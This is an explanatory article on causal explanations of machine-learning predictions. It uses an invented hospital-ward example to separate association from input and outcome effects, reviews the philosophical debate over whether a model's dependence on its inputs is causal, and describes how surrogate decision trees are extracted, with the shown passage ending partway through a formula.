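# Causal explanations of machine-learning predictions using causal models and approximate decision trees

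## What it means for a feature to matter to a prediction

Causal explanation of machine-learning predictions is a branch of explainable AI, the study of how to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable. Its purpose is to identify which features of a case cause a prediction and which only vary with it. Hospitals use machine-learning systems to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay. People who have to act on these estimates, or who are affected by them, often want to know the reasons behind them.

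Researchers explain predictions with two main tools. One is a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the system, that a person can read from top to bottom. The other is a causal model, which sets out how features, predictions and real outcomes depend on one another. Both tools produce statements such as "the blood marker mattered most", which could describe either the computer program or the disease. A doctor who mistakes a statement about the program for one about the disease could treat the marker and leave the disease untreated.

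### Models, predictions and trees

A learned model is a rule f that a computer has fitted to past cases. Each past case is a row in a table. Most columns hold features, which are recorded properties such as age or a laboratory result, and one column holds the outcome. Training adjusts f until its output is close to the recorded outcomes. For a new row x whose outcome is not yet known, the model returns the prediction f(x).

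A program computes a prediction from recorded data, so changing the data can change the prediction without changing the actual outcome. For example, if a clerk edits one number in a patient's file, the program may make a different prediction, but the patient will be just as ill as before. People easily confuse predictions with outcomes because both concern the same event.

Many learned models are black boxes, meaning that people can run them but cannot tell how they work. The formula may have millions of terms, or its owner may keep it secret. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) note in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that outside auditors often lack access to a model's inner workings because of intellectual-property concerns. These auditors can only feed in cases and collect the outputs.

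A decision tree is much easier to follow. In a tree for a hospital ward, the first question might be whether a certain blood marker is positive. Patients with a negative marker reach an end point, called a leaf, labelled "stable". Patients with a positive marker go on to a second question, whether they are over 70. Those over 70 reach a leaf labelled "will deteriorate", and the others reach another labelled "stable". Every patient follows exactly one path, and joining the answers along it with "and" gives the rule that applied, such as "if the marker is positive and the patient is over 70, the patient will deteriorate". If a tree predicts a number instead of a label, each leaf carries a number.

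A tree like this can be the learned model itself or a surrogate tree, which is fitted to another model's predictions to approximate that model. In both cases, the lines between the questions only sort patients into groups. The line from "marker positive" to "over 70" does not mean that the marker influences age.

### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second, while a missing arrow asserts that it does not (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger assumption than drawing one.

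The definitions that follow all use one invented example. Half of the patients on a ward have an infection, which raises the risk of deterioration from 0.2 to 0.8. A blood marker is positive in 90% of infected patients and negative in 90% of uninfected patients. The marker is a by-product of the infection and has no effect on deterioration. A learned model receives both infection status and the marker as inputs but uses only the marker. It outputs 1 ("will deteriorate") when the marker is positive and 0 when it is negative.

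The graph has three arrows. Infection points to the marker and to deterioration, and the marker points to the prediction. Adding a rule for each quantity turns the graph into a structural causal model, which a computer could run line by line:

- infection := yes for half of the patients
- marker := infection status, flipped in one case out of ten
- deterioration := yes with probability 0.8 if infected, 0.2 if not
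- prediction := marker

The model is deliberately unusual so that it separates quantities an ordinary model would combine. A sensible training procedure would select the infection column, which matches the outcome in 80% of cases, over the marker, which matches it in 74%.

Infection is a confounder here because it affects both the marker and deterioration, making the two vary together although neither affects the other. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same structure with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. A simple comparison of participants with non-participants therefore overstates the programme's effect on employment.

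Calling a quantity a confounder is a causal claim, so a computer cannot identify confounders just by searching the data for quantities that correlate with both the cause and the effect. As Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, a quantity midway on the path from cause to effect also correlates with both but does not confound them.

An intervention sets a quantity to a value from outside. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents this as a substitution in a structural causal model, in which a line assigning a constant replaces the line that normally determines the quantity. Intervening on the marker, for example, replaces the second line above with "marker := positive". This removes the arrow from infection to the marker and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The notation for an intervention is do(x).

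"Everything else stays the same" is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues call it autonomy and give cases where it fails, such as when a treatment changes the patient's behaviour or how the outcome is measured. An intervention also has to be reasonably definite. Their standard example of an indefinite one comes from the effect of obesity on heart disease. Diet and surgery both reduce weight, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on the heart. In the ward example, we assume that a drug can clear an infection and do nothing else.

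### Seeing and doing

p(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happened to hold, while p(y | do(x)) is the probability y would have if somebody set x for the whole population. The marker shows how much the two probabilities can differ.

Take 1,000 patients who match the stipulated rates exactly. There are 500 with the infection, of whom 450 have a positive marker. Another 50 positive markers come from the 500 patients without it. Of the 450 infected patients with a positive marker, 360 deteriorate, and so do 10 of the 50 uninfected ones. That makes 370 out of 500, so

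p(deterioration | marker positive) = 0.74.

Among the 500 patients with a negative marker, 130 deteriorate (40 infected and 90 uninfected), a rate of 0.26. The association between marker and outcome is 0.48, the difference between this rate and the rate among patients with a positive marker. The association is large, and a nurse would be right to use the marker to decide which patients to watch.

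Now suppose a technician gives every patient a harmless substance that turns the marker positive. Nobody's infection changes. Of the 500 infected patients 400 deteriorate, and of the 500 uninfected ones 100 do, so

p(deterioration | do(marker positive)) = 0.5.

A substance that turned every marker negative would also leave the figure at 0.5. The marker therefore has an effect of 0 on the outcome, even though its association with the outcome is 0.48.

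The two calculations average the same pair of risks, 0.8 and 0.2, with different weights. Writing m for the marker's value and i for infection status:

p(y | m) = Σᵢ p(i | m) · p(y | m, i)

p(y | do(m)) = Σᵢ p(i) · p(y | m, i)

For a positive marker, the formula for seeing uses the share of infected patients among those who test positive, 0.9, and the formula for doing uses their share on the whole ward, 0.5. The second formula is the usual way to remove a confounder's influence from observational data. Wang and colleagues state that it requires the table to leave out no other confounder, and both the infected and the uninfected group to include at least some patients with each marker value.

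Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, places seeing and doing on separate levels of a hierarchy. From records of past purchases, a shop can work out that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if it doubled a product's price, because past price rises happened under market conditions that may no longer hold. According to Pearl, collecting more passive data does not solve this problem. A third level holds retrospective questions about a single case, such as whether this patient would have recovered without the drug. Even a controlled experiment cannot generally answer these, since nobody can go back and repeat the same patient's case without the drug.

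We can use the ward example to check the claim about passive data by hand. Suppose the marker is a toxin that makes infection more likely, so the arrows run from marker to infection to deterioration. Suppose also that half of the patients carry the toxin, that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers become infected, and that the risks of deterioration remain 0.8 with infection and 0.2 without. The table of 1,000 patients is the same as before, row for row, but the effect of the marker on deterioration is now 0.48, because removing the toxin from everybody would prevent infections. No analysis of those three columns alone can determine whether the marker is a by-product or a toxin, but a biologist or an experiment could.

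Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence in the data are called Markov equivalent. Wang and colleagues note that extra assumptions about the form of the relationships can sometimes distinguish between them. In his 2009 survey, Pearl states as a general rule that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. He adds that, unlike most statistical assumptions, these continue to influence the answer as the sample grows.

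### Four claims about a feature

A feature might affect a learned model's prediction or the outcome itself, and there is more than one way to "change" a feature. This gives four claims to distinguish.

A feature's **association with the prediction** is the difference between the average prediction for cases that have the feature and the average for cases that do not. The model predicts 1 for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients, so infection has an association of 0.8 with the prediction. Anyone with a log of cases and outputs can compute the association, but it doesn't show why the feature and the prediction are related. Sani and colleagues describe a medical-imaging case in which a disease produces several findings on an X-ray. Only some of those findings influence the pixels that the model uses, but the others will probably correlate with the prediction too, because the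 same disease causes them all.

The **input effect** of a feature is the change in the model's prediction when we edit that feature's value and hold the other inputs fixed. For infection this is f(infected, m) − f(not infected, m), which is 0 for either marker value because the model ignores that column. For the marker it is 1. Measuring an input effect requires access to the model but no medical knowledge. The effect can differ from case to case. In the imaginary ward tree, raising a patient's recorded age from 60 to 75 changes the prediction only if the marker is positive.

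Much of the literature on attribution, which divides a prediction into shares for each input, concerns the choice between these two claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes what happens to the prediction when one forces a feature to a baseline value from what happens to the expected prediction when one observes the feature. For the infection column, forcing gives 0 and observing gives 0.8. The two answers are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data. The paper calls forcing "interventional", which can mislead readers because the intervention changes a value in the data and need not correspond to any change in a patient.

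A feature's **total effect on the prediction** is how much the prediction changes when the feature changes in the world, whatever it influences changes in response, and the model runs on the new values. Giving everybody the infection would make 90% of markers positive, and clearing it in everybody would leave 10% positive. So infection has a total effect of 0.8 on a model that doesn't use infection as an input. This figure depends on the graph as well as the model. If the marker were the toxin from the earlier variation, clearing infections would not change the marker, and the total effect would be 0.

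Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, gives a stranger case. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are statistically independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. X₁ nevertheless affects X₂, which equals X₁ times another random sign. The model outputs X₂, so flipping X₁ flips the prediction in every case. Yet the input effect of X₁ is 0, as is its association with the prediction. Its average total effect is also 0, because flipping X₁ raises the prediction as often as it lowers it. Most of the numbers in this field are averages, and an average of zero does not rule out an effect on each individual.

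In the imaging example, the model reads pixels, so "fluid in the lung" is not an input that someone could edit while holding the other inputs fixed. It therefore has no input effect as defined here. Its total effect is still meaningful, because we can ask how the prediction would change if the fluid in the lung changed and the image were taken again.

**Effect on the outcome.** A feature can also matter by affecting the outcome itself, regardless of what the model predicts. The rate of deterioration would be 0.8 if everybody were infected and 0.2 if nobody were, so infection has an effect of 0.6. Changing the marker would have no effect. Zhao classes this question as "explaining the real world" and questions about the fitted model, f̂, as "explaining a machine".

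The difference between changing a prediction and changing the real outcome matters most to people who receive advice. Some explanation methods offer recourse, which is a suggestion of what a person could change to get a better decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) objects that earlier methods aimed only to change the prediction. It gives the example of treating someone's symptoms, which may change a model's diagnosis without affecting whether the person is infected. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) traces the problem to training. A model learns the correlations in its data, which may not match real-world causes, so a loan applicant can follow the advice and be no more likely to repay.

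The whole example fits in one table. The fourth row, association with the outcome, is there for comparison.

| Quantity | Infection | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the prediction | 0.8 | 1 |
| Input effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect on the prediction | 0.8 | 1 |
| Association with the outcome | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Effect on the outcome | 0.6 | 0 |

If the hospital replaces the model with one that reads only the infection column, the input effects swap: 1 for infection and 0 for the marker. The marker's total effect on the prediction falls to 0 while its association with the prediction is still 0.8. The last two rows do not move, because no patient's body depends on which program the hospital bought. (This assumes that nobody acts on the prediction. Once doctors treat the patients whom the model flags, there is an arrow from prediction to outcome and the sums change.)

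### How far apart the numbers get in practice

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses five small causal patterns to examine why a feature's true effect on an outcome can differ from its importance to a model's predictions. It measures importance with SHAP, a widely used attribution method that scores how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. A direct cause of the outcome scores high on both effect and importance. A feature that the outcome causes, as an illness causes a fever, predicts the outcome well but has no effect on it. The same is true of a feature caused jointly by the outcome and something else. In a chain where one feature affects the outcome only through a second, the first has a large effect but low importance, because the second already provides all the information the model needs. A feature that shares an observed common cause with the outcome scores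 low on both, because the common cause is already available to the model and the feature adds nothing to it.

Recording the confounder does not always stop a model from using the confounded feature. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew that advertising had no effect on renewals. Two recorded features, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, drove both the advertising budget and renewals. The model had both features but still gave advertising a positive role, because the training procedure favoured simple models and a single feature that summarises several causes helps keep a model simple.

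Advertising was one of the three features with the highest SHAP importance in that model, and the other two were also misleading. Customers who reported more bugs got higher predicted renewal rates, although reporting a bug had no effect and running into one made renewal less likely. The hidden cause was need for the product, since customers who needed it used it more, reported more bugs and stayed. A discount slightly raised the chance of renewal, but larger discounts went with lower predictions because the sales staff gave the largest ones to customers they expected to lose. The apparent effect was about right only for the state of the regional economy, which had strong variation of its own.

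The model is still useful for prediction. Dillon and colleagues point out that a finance department can reasonably use the correlation between bug reports and renewals to forecast next year's revenue. The error begins when a second team uses the same chart to decide what to change.

Real data show a similar split, though the true effects are less certain. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) compares the features that drive a forecasting model with estimates of what raises the probability of a crisis three months later. The local level of food prices was the model's most important feature by a SHAP measure but had no detectable effect, though one may still exist. Acute rainfall deficit had an estimated effect of about 1.9 percentage points. SHAP importance here largely reflects differences between places, whereas the causal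 estimate concerns a shock within one place. A price level that distinguishes chronically poor districts could therefore easily rank first by SHAP without having a detectable causal effect. This difference helps explain the divergence, but it does not justify reading the SHAP ranking as a ranking of causes.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly labelled a brain scan as showing cancer, but an explanation tool found that the classification was based on the eyeball instead of the tumour. The eyeball did cause the model's output, and knowing this helps anyone deciding whether to trust the model. The eyeball makes no sense as an explanation of the cancer itself, so people are unlikely to read the finding that way. They are more likely to make this mistake in CHAI's other example, where a tool identifies low blood pressure as the main factor behind a sepsis warning.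 A clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool has only identified which feature the model used.

### Which number answers the question

Researchers have long argued over which kind of attribution is correct. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that it depends on the application. They tried forcing and observing on two real problems, credit risk and biological discovery, and a different choice did better in each. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that the main questions of explainable AI are all causal queries, which the true causal model of the situation would answer completely. This holds for the ward, where the four lines of the structural model generate every entry in the table. In real problems nobody has the true model, and the entries differ greatly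 in how much of it they need. The input effect can be computed from the program alone, but the effect on the outcome requires the part of the model that is hardest to get.

An engineer checking whether the program ignores the infection column, as documented, needs the input effect of infection, which is 0. A manager planning an infection-control campaign who wants to know how many fewer alarms the program will raise needs the total effect on the prediction, 0.8. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the effect on the outcome, 0.6. A nurse who has only the infection chart and wants to guess which patients the program has flagged can use the association. A patient who asks "why this prediction?" may want any of these numbers. European law now refers to a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions in high-risk settings, as Flaxman and colleagues note, but that phrase alone does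 not specify which row of the table an explanation should report.

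## Whether a prediction's dependence on its inputs is causal

If a clerk changes the marker column in a patient's file from positive to negative, the ward model's prediction changes from 1 to 0. Calling this change an input *effect* implies that the recorded marker causes the prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some treat a learned model like any other system in which changing one thing changes another. Others regard it as a mathematical function, whose inputs do not cause its outputs, just as the number 3 does not cause its square to be 9.

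### Woodward's account of causes and explanations

The case for calling the dependence causal relies on the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of causation, which *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies to algorithms. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, even if nobody carries it out.

Woodward's definition of an intervention is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. Take the technician who gives patients a substance that turns their blood marker positive, in order to see whether the marker affects deterioration. This is an intervention on the marker only if four conditions hold:

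- The substance really does change the marker.
- While it acts, the marker no longer depends on its usual cause, the infection.
- The substance has no effect on deterioration except through the marker. A toxic substance would break this condition.
- Who receives the substance is unrelated to other causes of deterioration. If the technician treated mainly infected patients, the treated group would deteriorate more often even though the substance did nothing to them.

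These conditions already use the idea of one thing affecting another, so Woodward does not reduce causation to anything simpler. The definition is still useful, because someone who already knows that the substance is harmless can use the definition to find out whether the marker matters.

For Woodward, an explanation consists of a generalization relating changes in X to changes in Y, together with a statement of X's actual value. Both the explanation and the fact it explains must be at least approximately true. The generalization must give the actual value of Y when an intervention sets X to its actual value. It must also correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other setting of X. In the ward example, "the prediction is 1 if the recorded marker is positive and 0 if it is negative" and "this patient's recorded marker is positive" together explain a prediction of 1. Woodward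 meant these conditions as a minimum, so the generalization may be wrong about other cases.

Philosophers use a flagpole to show that explanations have a direction. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows the angle can calculate either length from the other. Yet only the pole explains the shadow, because of how each responds to interventions. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow by two metres, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow does not change the pole's height.

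### Buijsman's definition for algorithms

Buijsman then considers an algorithm that calculates a pole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun. Here the shadow does explain the result, because someone who enters a shadow length of 8 metres instead of 10 gets a different height, although the pole itself has not changed. He is concerned with how an algorithm's inputs cause its outputs, which can run in the opposite direction to causation in the world. For example, an infection causes the blood marker, but when a program diagnoses infections from that marker, the recorded marker explains the diagnosis.

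His definition adapts Woodward's minimum. Let f be the learned model and x₁ the input whose output we want to explain. An explanation is a generalization G such that

G(x₁) = f(x₁) ± ε,

and for at least one other input x₂,

G(x₂) = f(x₂) ± ε, where f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂).

The number ε is the largest error we choose to accept. Suppose a lender's model scores one applicant 0.30 and another, who earns more, 0.70. A rule based on income that scores them 0.32 and 0.67 meets the definition with ε set at 0.05.

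A rule that ignores every input can pass if ε is too large. For example, if the two scores are 0.50 and 0.52, a rule that always gives 0.51 is within 0.01 of both. Requiring the two scores to differ by more than 2ε would exclude such rules, because no single number would then be within ε of both.

Decision trees pass Buijsman's test almost automatically. If the branches that a case did not follow end in different labels, they show how different inputs would have changed the prediction. Whether a tree that only approximates a model can explain it is a separate question. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its classification, do not pass, because they show which pixels matter but not how. Buijsman still thinks they are valuable for finding mistakes. If a map for a tank detector highlights the sky, an engineer can tell that something is wrong without a full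 explanation.

A tool called LORE comes close to passing. For a rejected loan applicant, it might return the rule "if under 26, a clerk, with an income of 800 and no car, then deny" and the separate rule "if income is above 900, then grant". Neither covers an applicant who earns 850. Buijsman objects that no single generalization covers both the actual rejection and the alternative.

### Rules and single counterfactuals

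Many explanation tools give only a counterfactual, a statement of how the output would have differed if the input had been different. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an explanation should take this form, for example by telling an applicant that they got one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have got another score if those values had been different. Buijsman argues that such a counterfactual explains something only when it suggests a rule.

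His example is a window broken by a baseball. He thinks "if the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" works as an explanation because listeners already know that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" can also be true, since stronger gravity could have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But a listener who does not know the physics learns very little from it.

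The same problem arises with learned models. A loan model may not follow a simple rule connecting income to the amount an applicant can borrow, though an applicant who hears that a higher income would have secured the loan will naturally assume that it does. Buijsman also describes an image classifier that labels a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana but labels the picture correctly when the shovel is red or blue. Comparing the pictures shows that the colour matters, but not whether the model responds to yellow shovels in particular or to any picture that is mostly yellow.

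Buijsman cites several user studies in support of rules. Lim and colleagues found in 2009 and 2013 that people who saw a system's decision rules predicted its behaviour most accurately. Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw explanations of individual predictions drew general conclusions from them that were usually wrong.

The most direct comparison is van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 study of a system that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual examples for each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, but no better at predicting the advice itself.

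That is a mixed result for Buijsman, who suggests testing explanations by how well users can predict an algorithm's output. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to a single decision. Under one rule, for example, the system would have advised a normal dose if the person's alcohol intake had been one unit or less. This is close to a counterfactual, so the study does not show how people would do with a rule that covers many decisions. Its evidence that a couple of examples teach people little is stronger than its evidence that rules teach them a lot.

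An accurate rule can also be useless. For example, a table listing every possible input with its output would match f exactly but wouldn't help anyone understand the model. Buijsman therefore adds criteria for how deep an explanation is. One is that the best explanation is general without bringing in irrelevant possibilities, which he takes from Woodward's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also gives the right answer for other shades of red. But "because the card was red, or food, or a tickle on the chin" is worse, even though it covers more cases, because food and tickling had nothing to do with this peck.

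Buijsman also prefers generalizations that apply to more than one model. One image classifier recognised a fish called a tench by the fingers around it, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The general explanation is that models pick up irrelevant features that correlate closely with the right answer in the training data. This explanation applies to many other classifiers and suggests a remedy, adding photographs of tench without fingers. For similar reasons, Buijsman thinks a small decision tree may sometimes explain more than a larger, slightly more accurate one.

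### The explanation game

The other main use of Woodward's account is the "explanation game" that Watson and Floridi proposed in 2021. Alice wants to understand a prediction, and Bob, who can run the model on any input, helps her. Alice first specifies which other prediction she wants to compare it with, the terms she wants the answer in, and what she has to decide. If a model classifies a handwritten 1 as a 7, she might ask why the model did not predict 1, and want an answer in terms of lines and curves instead of pixels. Bob approximates the model with a simpler one, usually concentrating on inputs close to the one in question. Alice asks him what-if questions until she can answer them herself.

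Watson and Floridi score the result on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy depends on how well Bob's simpler model matches f, simplicity on how well Alice can predict that model's outputs, and relevance on how much the explanation helps with her decision. Improving one score can lower another, so the players look for the best available trade-offs, and there may be no single best explanation.

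Relevance is an addition to Woodward's minimum, and Watson and Floridi illustrate why it is needed with a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. The bank rejects a poor black woman and tells her that her finances were the reason. This is true, since she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy, but she would also have got it if she had been white. The two explanations are equally accurate and simple, but she would learn only from the one about race that she may have grounds to sue.

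Watson and Floridi also point out that a learned model is much easier to experiment on than most natural systems. Its inputs determine its output, so no unrecorded confounder can interfere, and rerunning it takes little effort. This advantage disappears when the question extends beyond the model's inputs. To find out how race affects a prediction through a person's postcode, for example, an analyst needs a causal model of where people live and must account for the usual confounders.

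Buijsman's account is broader than the game because it is not limited to explaining individual predictions and it allows one explanation to cover several models.

### The objection that learned models are mathematics

Buijsman has since concluded that these explanations are not, strictly speaking, causal. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, includes his own earlier paper among those that apply theories of scientific explanation to learned models without considering what kind of thing a model is. His argument has four steps:

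1. Explainable AI aims to explain learned models, as opposed to the particular computers that run them.
2. A learned model is an abstract object.
3. Abstract objects do not cause anything, and nothing causes them to have the properties they have.
4. So a learned model's inputs do not cause its outputs, and an explanation of those outputs is not causal.

He assumes the third step and mostly defends the second, with two arguments. The first is that training consists of fitting a function to pairs of inputs and outcomes, and functions are mathematical objects. The second is that a learned model is software, which several philosophers now define as a specification that physical machines can carry out. The same program can run on a laptop and on a hospital server, and if a damaged chip makes the laptop print the wrong number, we say that the laptop ran the program incorrectly, not that the program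 has changed. That makes sense only if the program is something other than what happens on the laptop.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez also denies that theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. He is responding to Erasmus and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that four such theories do apply. In a passage Buijsman quotes, they describe feeding a mammogram into a neural network, and the operations that follow in each layer, as a causal process.

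### A running program has causes

The obvious reply to Buijsman is that a running program is a physical process. When a clerk types a new value into a patient's file, the computer's memory changes, later operations read that memory, and the screen shows a different result. If the clerk changes only that value, and no other fault or change interferes, the edit meets all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

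Buijsman accepts that causal processes take place on the chip, but he answers that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function and have no interest in the electronics. That may well be true, but an explanation can leave out physical detail and still be causal. "The window broke because the ball was going fast" is a causal explanation that does not mention molecules, and Woodward's pigeon explanation improves when we leave out the exact shade of red. "The program flagged the patient because the recorded marker was positive" could likewise describe a physical process without describing the chip.

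It helps to ask what needs explaining. That f(x) = 1 is a mathematical fact, true even if nobody runs the program. An alarm going off on a ward is an event, and it has causes. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recommends stating both which part of machine learning we want to explain and which part we are using to explain it, and notes that some explanations are mathematical and involve no causes. Buijsman's objection is sound for someone studying f as a function, but a nurse who wants to know why the alarm went off is asking about an event.

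The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a patient's marker is negative, but a memory fault turns the stored value positive and the alarm goes off. The correct output for this patient is 0, so f alone cannot explain the alarm. To explain it, an engineer has to find the fault. Buijsman rightly uses malfunctions like this to show that a model is distinct from any one run of it, but they show equally well that the run has its own causes.

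Explanations at the other extreme do not concern any particular run. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness by Kleinberg and colleagues, which he states in terms of two groups of people. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other carry a disease, and a test flags 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers in both groups. It will flag 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of the first group, but only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the second. To flag the same overall share of each group while keeping the rates for carriers and non-carriers equal across groups, either the groups must have the same disease rate or the test must flag carriers and non-carriers equally often, which would make it worthless. No engineer can program a way around this, so it is hard to see what a causal explanation would add.

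### What remains without the word "causal"

Buijsman thinks that most of Woodward's account survives if we drop the word "causal" and speak of counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been y′ had the input been x′. He restates the four conditions for an intervention without causal language. Someone can change an input's value, and the new value does not depend on whatever normally sets that input. The change can reach the output only through f, and the other inputs can stay the same. On this view, researchers can still use structural equations to study models without calling the relations causal.

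Counterfactuals in mathematics can seem meaningless, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. To make sense of them, Buijsman uses a theory from Baron and colleagues that allows for impossible worlds. Questions about a model's inputs do not seem to need impossible worlds, because we can find what the model would have predicted for x′ by calculating f(x′) with the function we already have.

The direction of explanation is a harder problem, which the flagpole example also raised. In the ward model, if the recorded marker had been negative, the prediction would have been 0. It also seems true that if the prediction had been 0, the recorded marker would have been negative. We therefore need a reason why the marker explains the prediction and not the other way round. Some philosophers answer that many inputs usually lead to the same output, so a different output does not determine any one input. Buijsman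 replies that tools for algorithmic recourse do identify a single input, because they use a distance measure to find the closest one that would produce the desired output.

He bases his own solution on the order in which a program runs. The computer reads the input before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output partway through a run does not change the input. He acknowledges that this solution can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run the program.

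This makes the non-causal account more dependent on causation than it first appears. A defender could say that the order of steps is part of the program's specification, and so is abstract too. That works if a learned model is software, but not if it is simply a function, because a function pairs inputs with outputs and has no steps. So of Buijsman's two arguments that models are abstract, only the one about software lets him give explanations a direction.

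### Dependence and truth

Durán (2025), in *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, makes separate criticisms of the explanation game and Buijsman's 2022 account that would still apply if the word "causal" were removed. He credits both with progress but argues that they fall short on questions about *why* an algorithm produced an output. He raises two issues from the philosophy of science. One is how to identify the relation of dependence that makes an explanation work. The other is whether an explanation has to be true, a requirement philosophers call factivity, and what might replace that requirement.

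The ward model shows why dependence is a difficulty for Buijsman's formula. The model predicts 1 for an infected patient with a positive marker and 0 for an uninfected patient with a negative marker. The rule "predict 1 if the patient is infected" matches both predictions, and the predictions differ, so the rule satisfies the formula even though the model does not use the infection column. The rule fails Woodward's original version, which requires an intervention on infection status in the file that leaves the marker alone, because that intervention does not change the prediction. Anyone using Buijsman's formula should therefore still require an intervention, as Woodward does, rather than accept two cases that happen to fit.

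Woodward already allows a generalization to be only approximately true, and Buijsman's ε limits how far off it may be at the cases it has to cover. Neither requires it to be right everywhere. How much error is acceptable becomes a pressing question when a small tree is used to explain a very complicated model.

### What difference the dispute makes

An analyst measuring input effects will get the same numbers whether or not the dependence counts as causal. The analyst can state the finding in full as "Editing this value changes the prediction from 1 to 0", without using the word "cause". This wording is also less likely to mislead a doctor into thinking that the value affects the disease. Buijsman (2023) warns in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that even a very accurate model may be a poor guide to what affects the disease.

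The dispute has more influence on what an auditor examines. If the auditor is examining the function, one analysis will hold for every computer that runs it correctly. If the auditor is examining a decision that somebody received, they also have to check how staff entered the data, which version of the program was running and whether anything malfunctioned.

Whether this dependence is causal also matters for total effects on the prediction, such as the fall in alarms when a hospital clears infections. The infection, the blood marker and the alarm are physical events, and each changes the next, while the function f stays the same.

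## How a decision tree is extracted from a learned model

To build a surrogate tree, an analyst runs the learned model on many inputs, records its predictions, and fits a small tree to those predictions instead of to the real outcomes.

In the ward example, this relabelling changes the tree. Infection is the best predictor of deterioration in the table of 1,000 patients, so a tree fitted to deterioration splits first on whether the patient is infected. When the analyst replaces the deterioration column with the ward model's predictions and fits a new tree, that tree describes the model rather than the patients. It splits only once, on whether the marker is positive, because the marker determines the model's prediction for every patient.

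Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues call this technique oracle coaching in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), where the oracle is the model that supplies the labels. Craven and Shavlik published an early method, TREPAN, for neural networks in 1996. TREPAN's questions take an "m-of-n" form (State, Ruggieri and Turini, *REASONX*, 2026). A 2-of-3 question on the ward might be whether a patient has at least two of fever, a fast pulse and a positive marker. One such question can replace several ordinary ones, though it takes longer to read.

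Analysts usually measure fidelity on cases they did not use to fit the tree. If the model outputs labels, the simplest measure is the share of those cases on which the tree and the model agree. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, point out that a closer match makes a better explanation even if the model predicts badly, so a good tree reproduces the model's mistakes.

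### Inventing patients

Relabelling the existing table often isn't enough. Each question splits the cases into smaller groups, so a table of 400 patients leaves an average of 25 per group after four questions. If there are hundreds of features, one of them will probably separate those 25 patients well by chance. The tree then overfits, meaning it includes chance patterns in the sample that do not hold for new cases.

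Someone fitting a tree to real outcomes would have to find more patients. But a learned model can label patients who do not exist, and Bastani and colleagues use this to produce as much data as the tree needs. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate how the features are distributed in the original data. Call this distribution P.
2. Start with a tree that has one leaf, labelled with the model's most common prediction.
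3. For each leaf, generate n new cases that would end up there, and run f on them.
4. For each leaf, find the question that best separates the cases by their predictions.
5. Split the leaf where the best question brings the largest improvement, then return to step 3 for the two new leaves. Stop when the tree reaches a chosen size or no split would improve it.

The algorithm models P as a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians, or bell curves, which describes the population as several overlapping clumps of cases. "Axis-aligned" means that features vary independently within each clump, though they can still be correlated across the whole population. For example, if one clump is young people with low blood pressure and another is older people with high blood pressure, blood pressure will rise with age in the mixture.

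Independence within clumps makes step 3 easy. The questions leading to a leaf give each feature i a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ, either of which may be infinite. The algorithm first chooses a clump j with probability proportional to

φⱼ · Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

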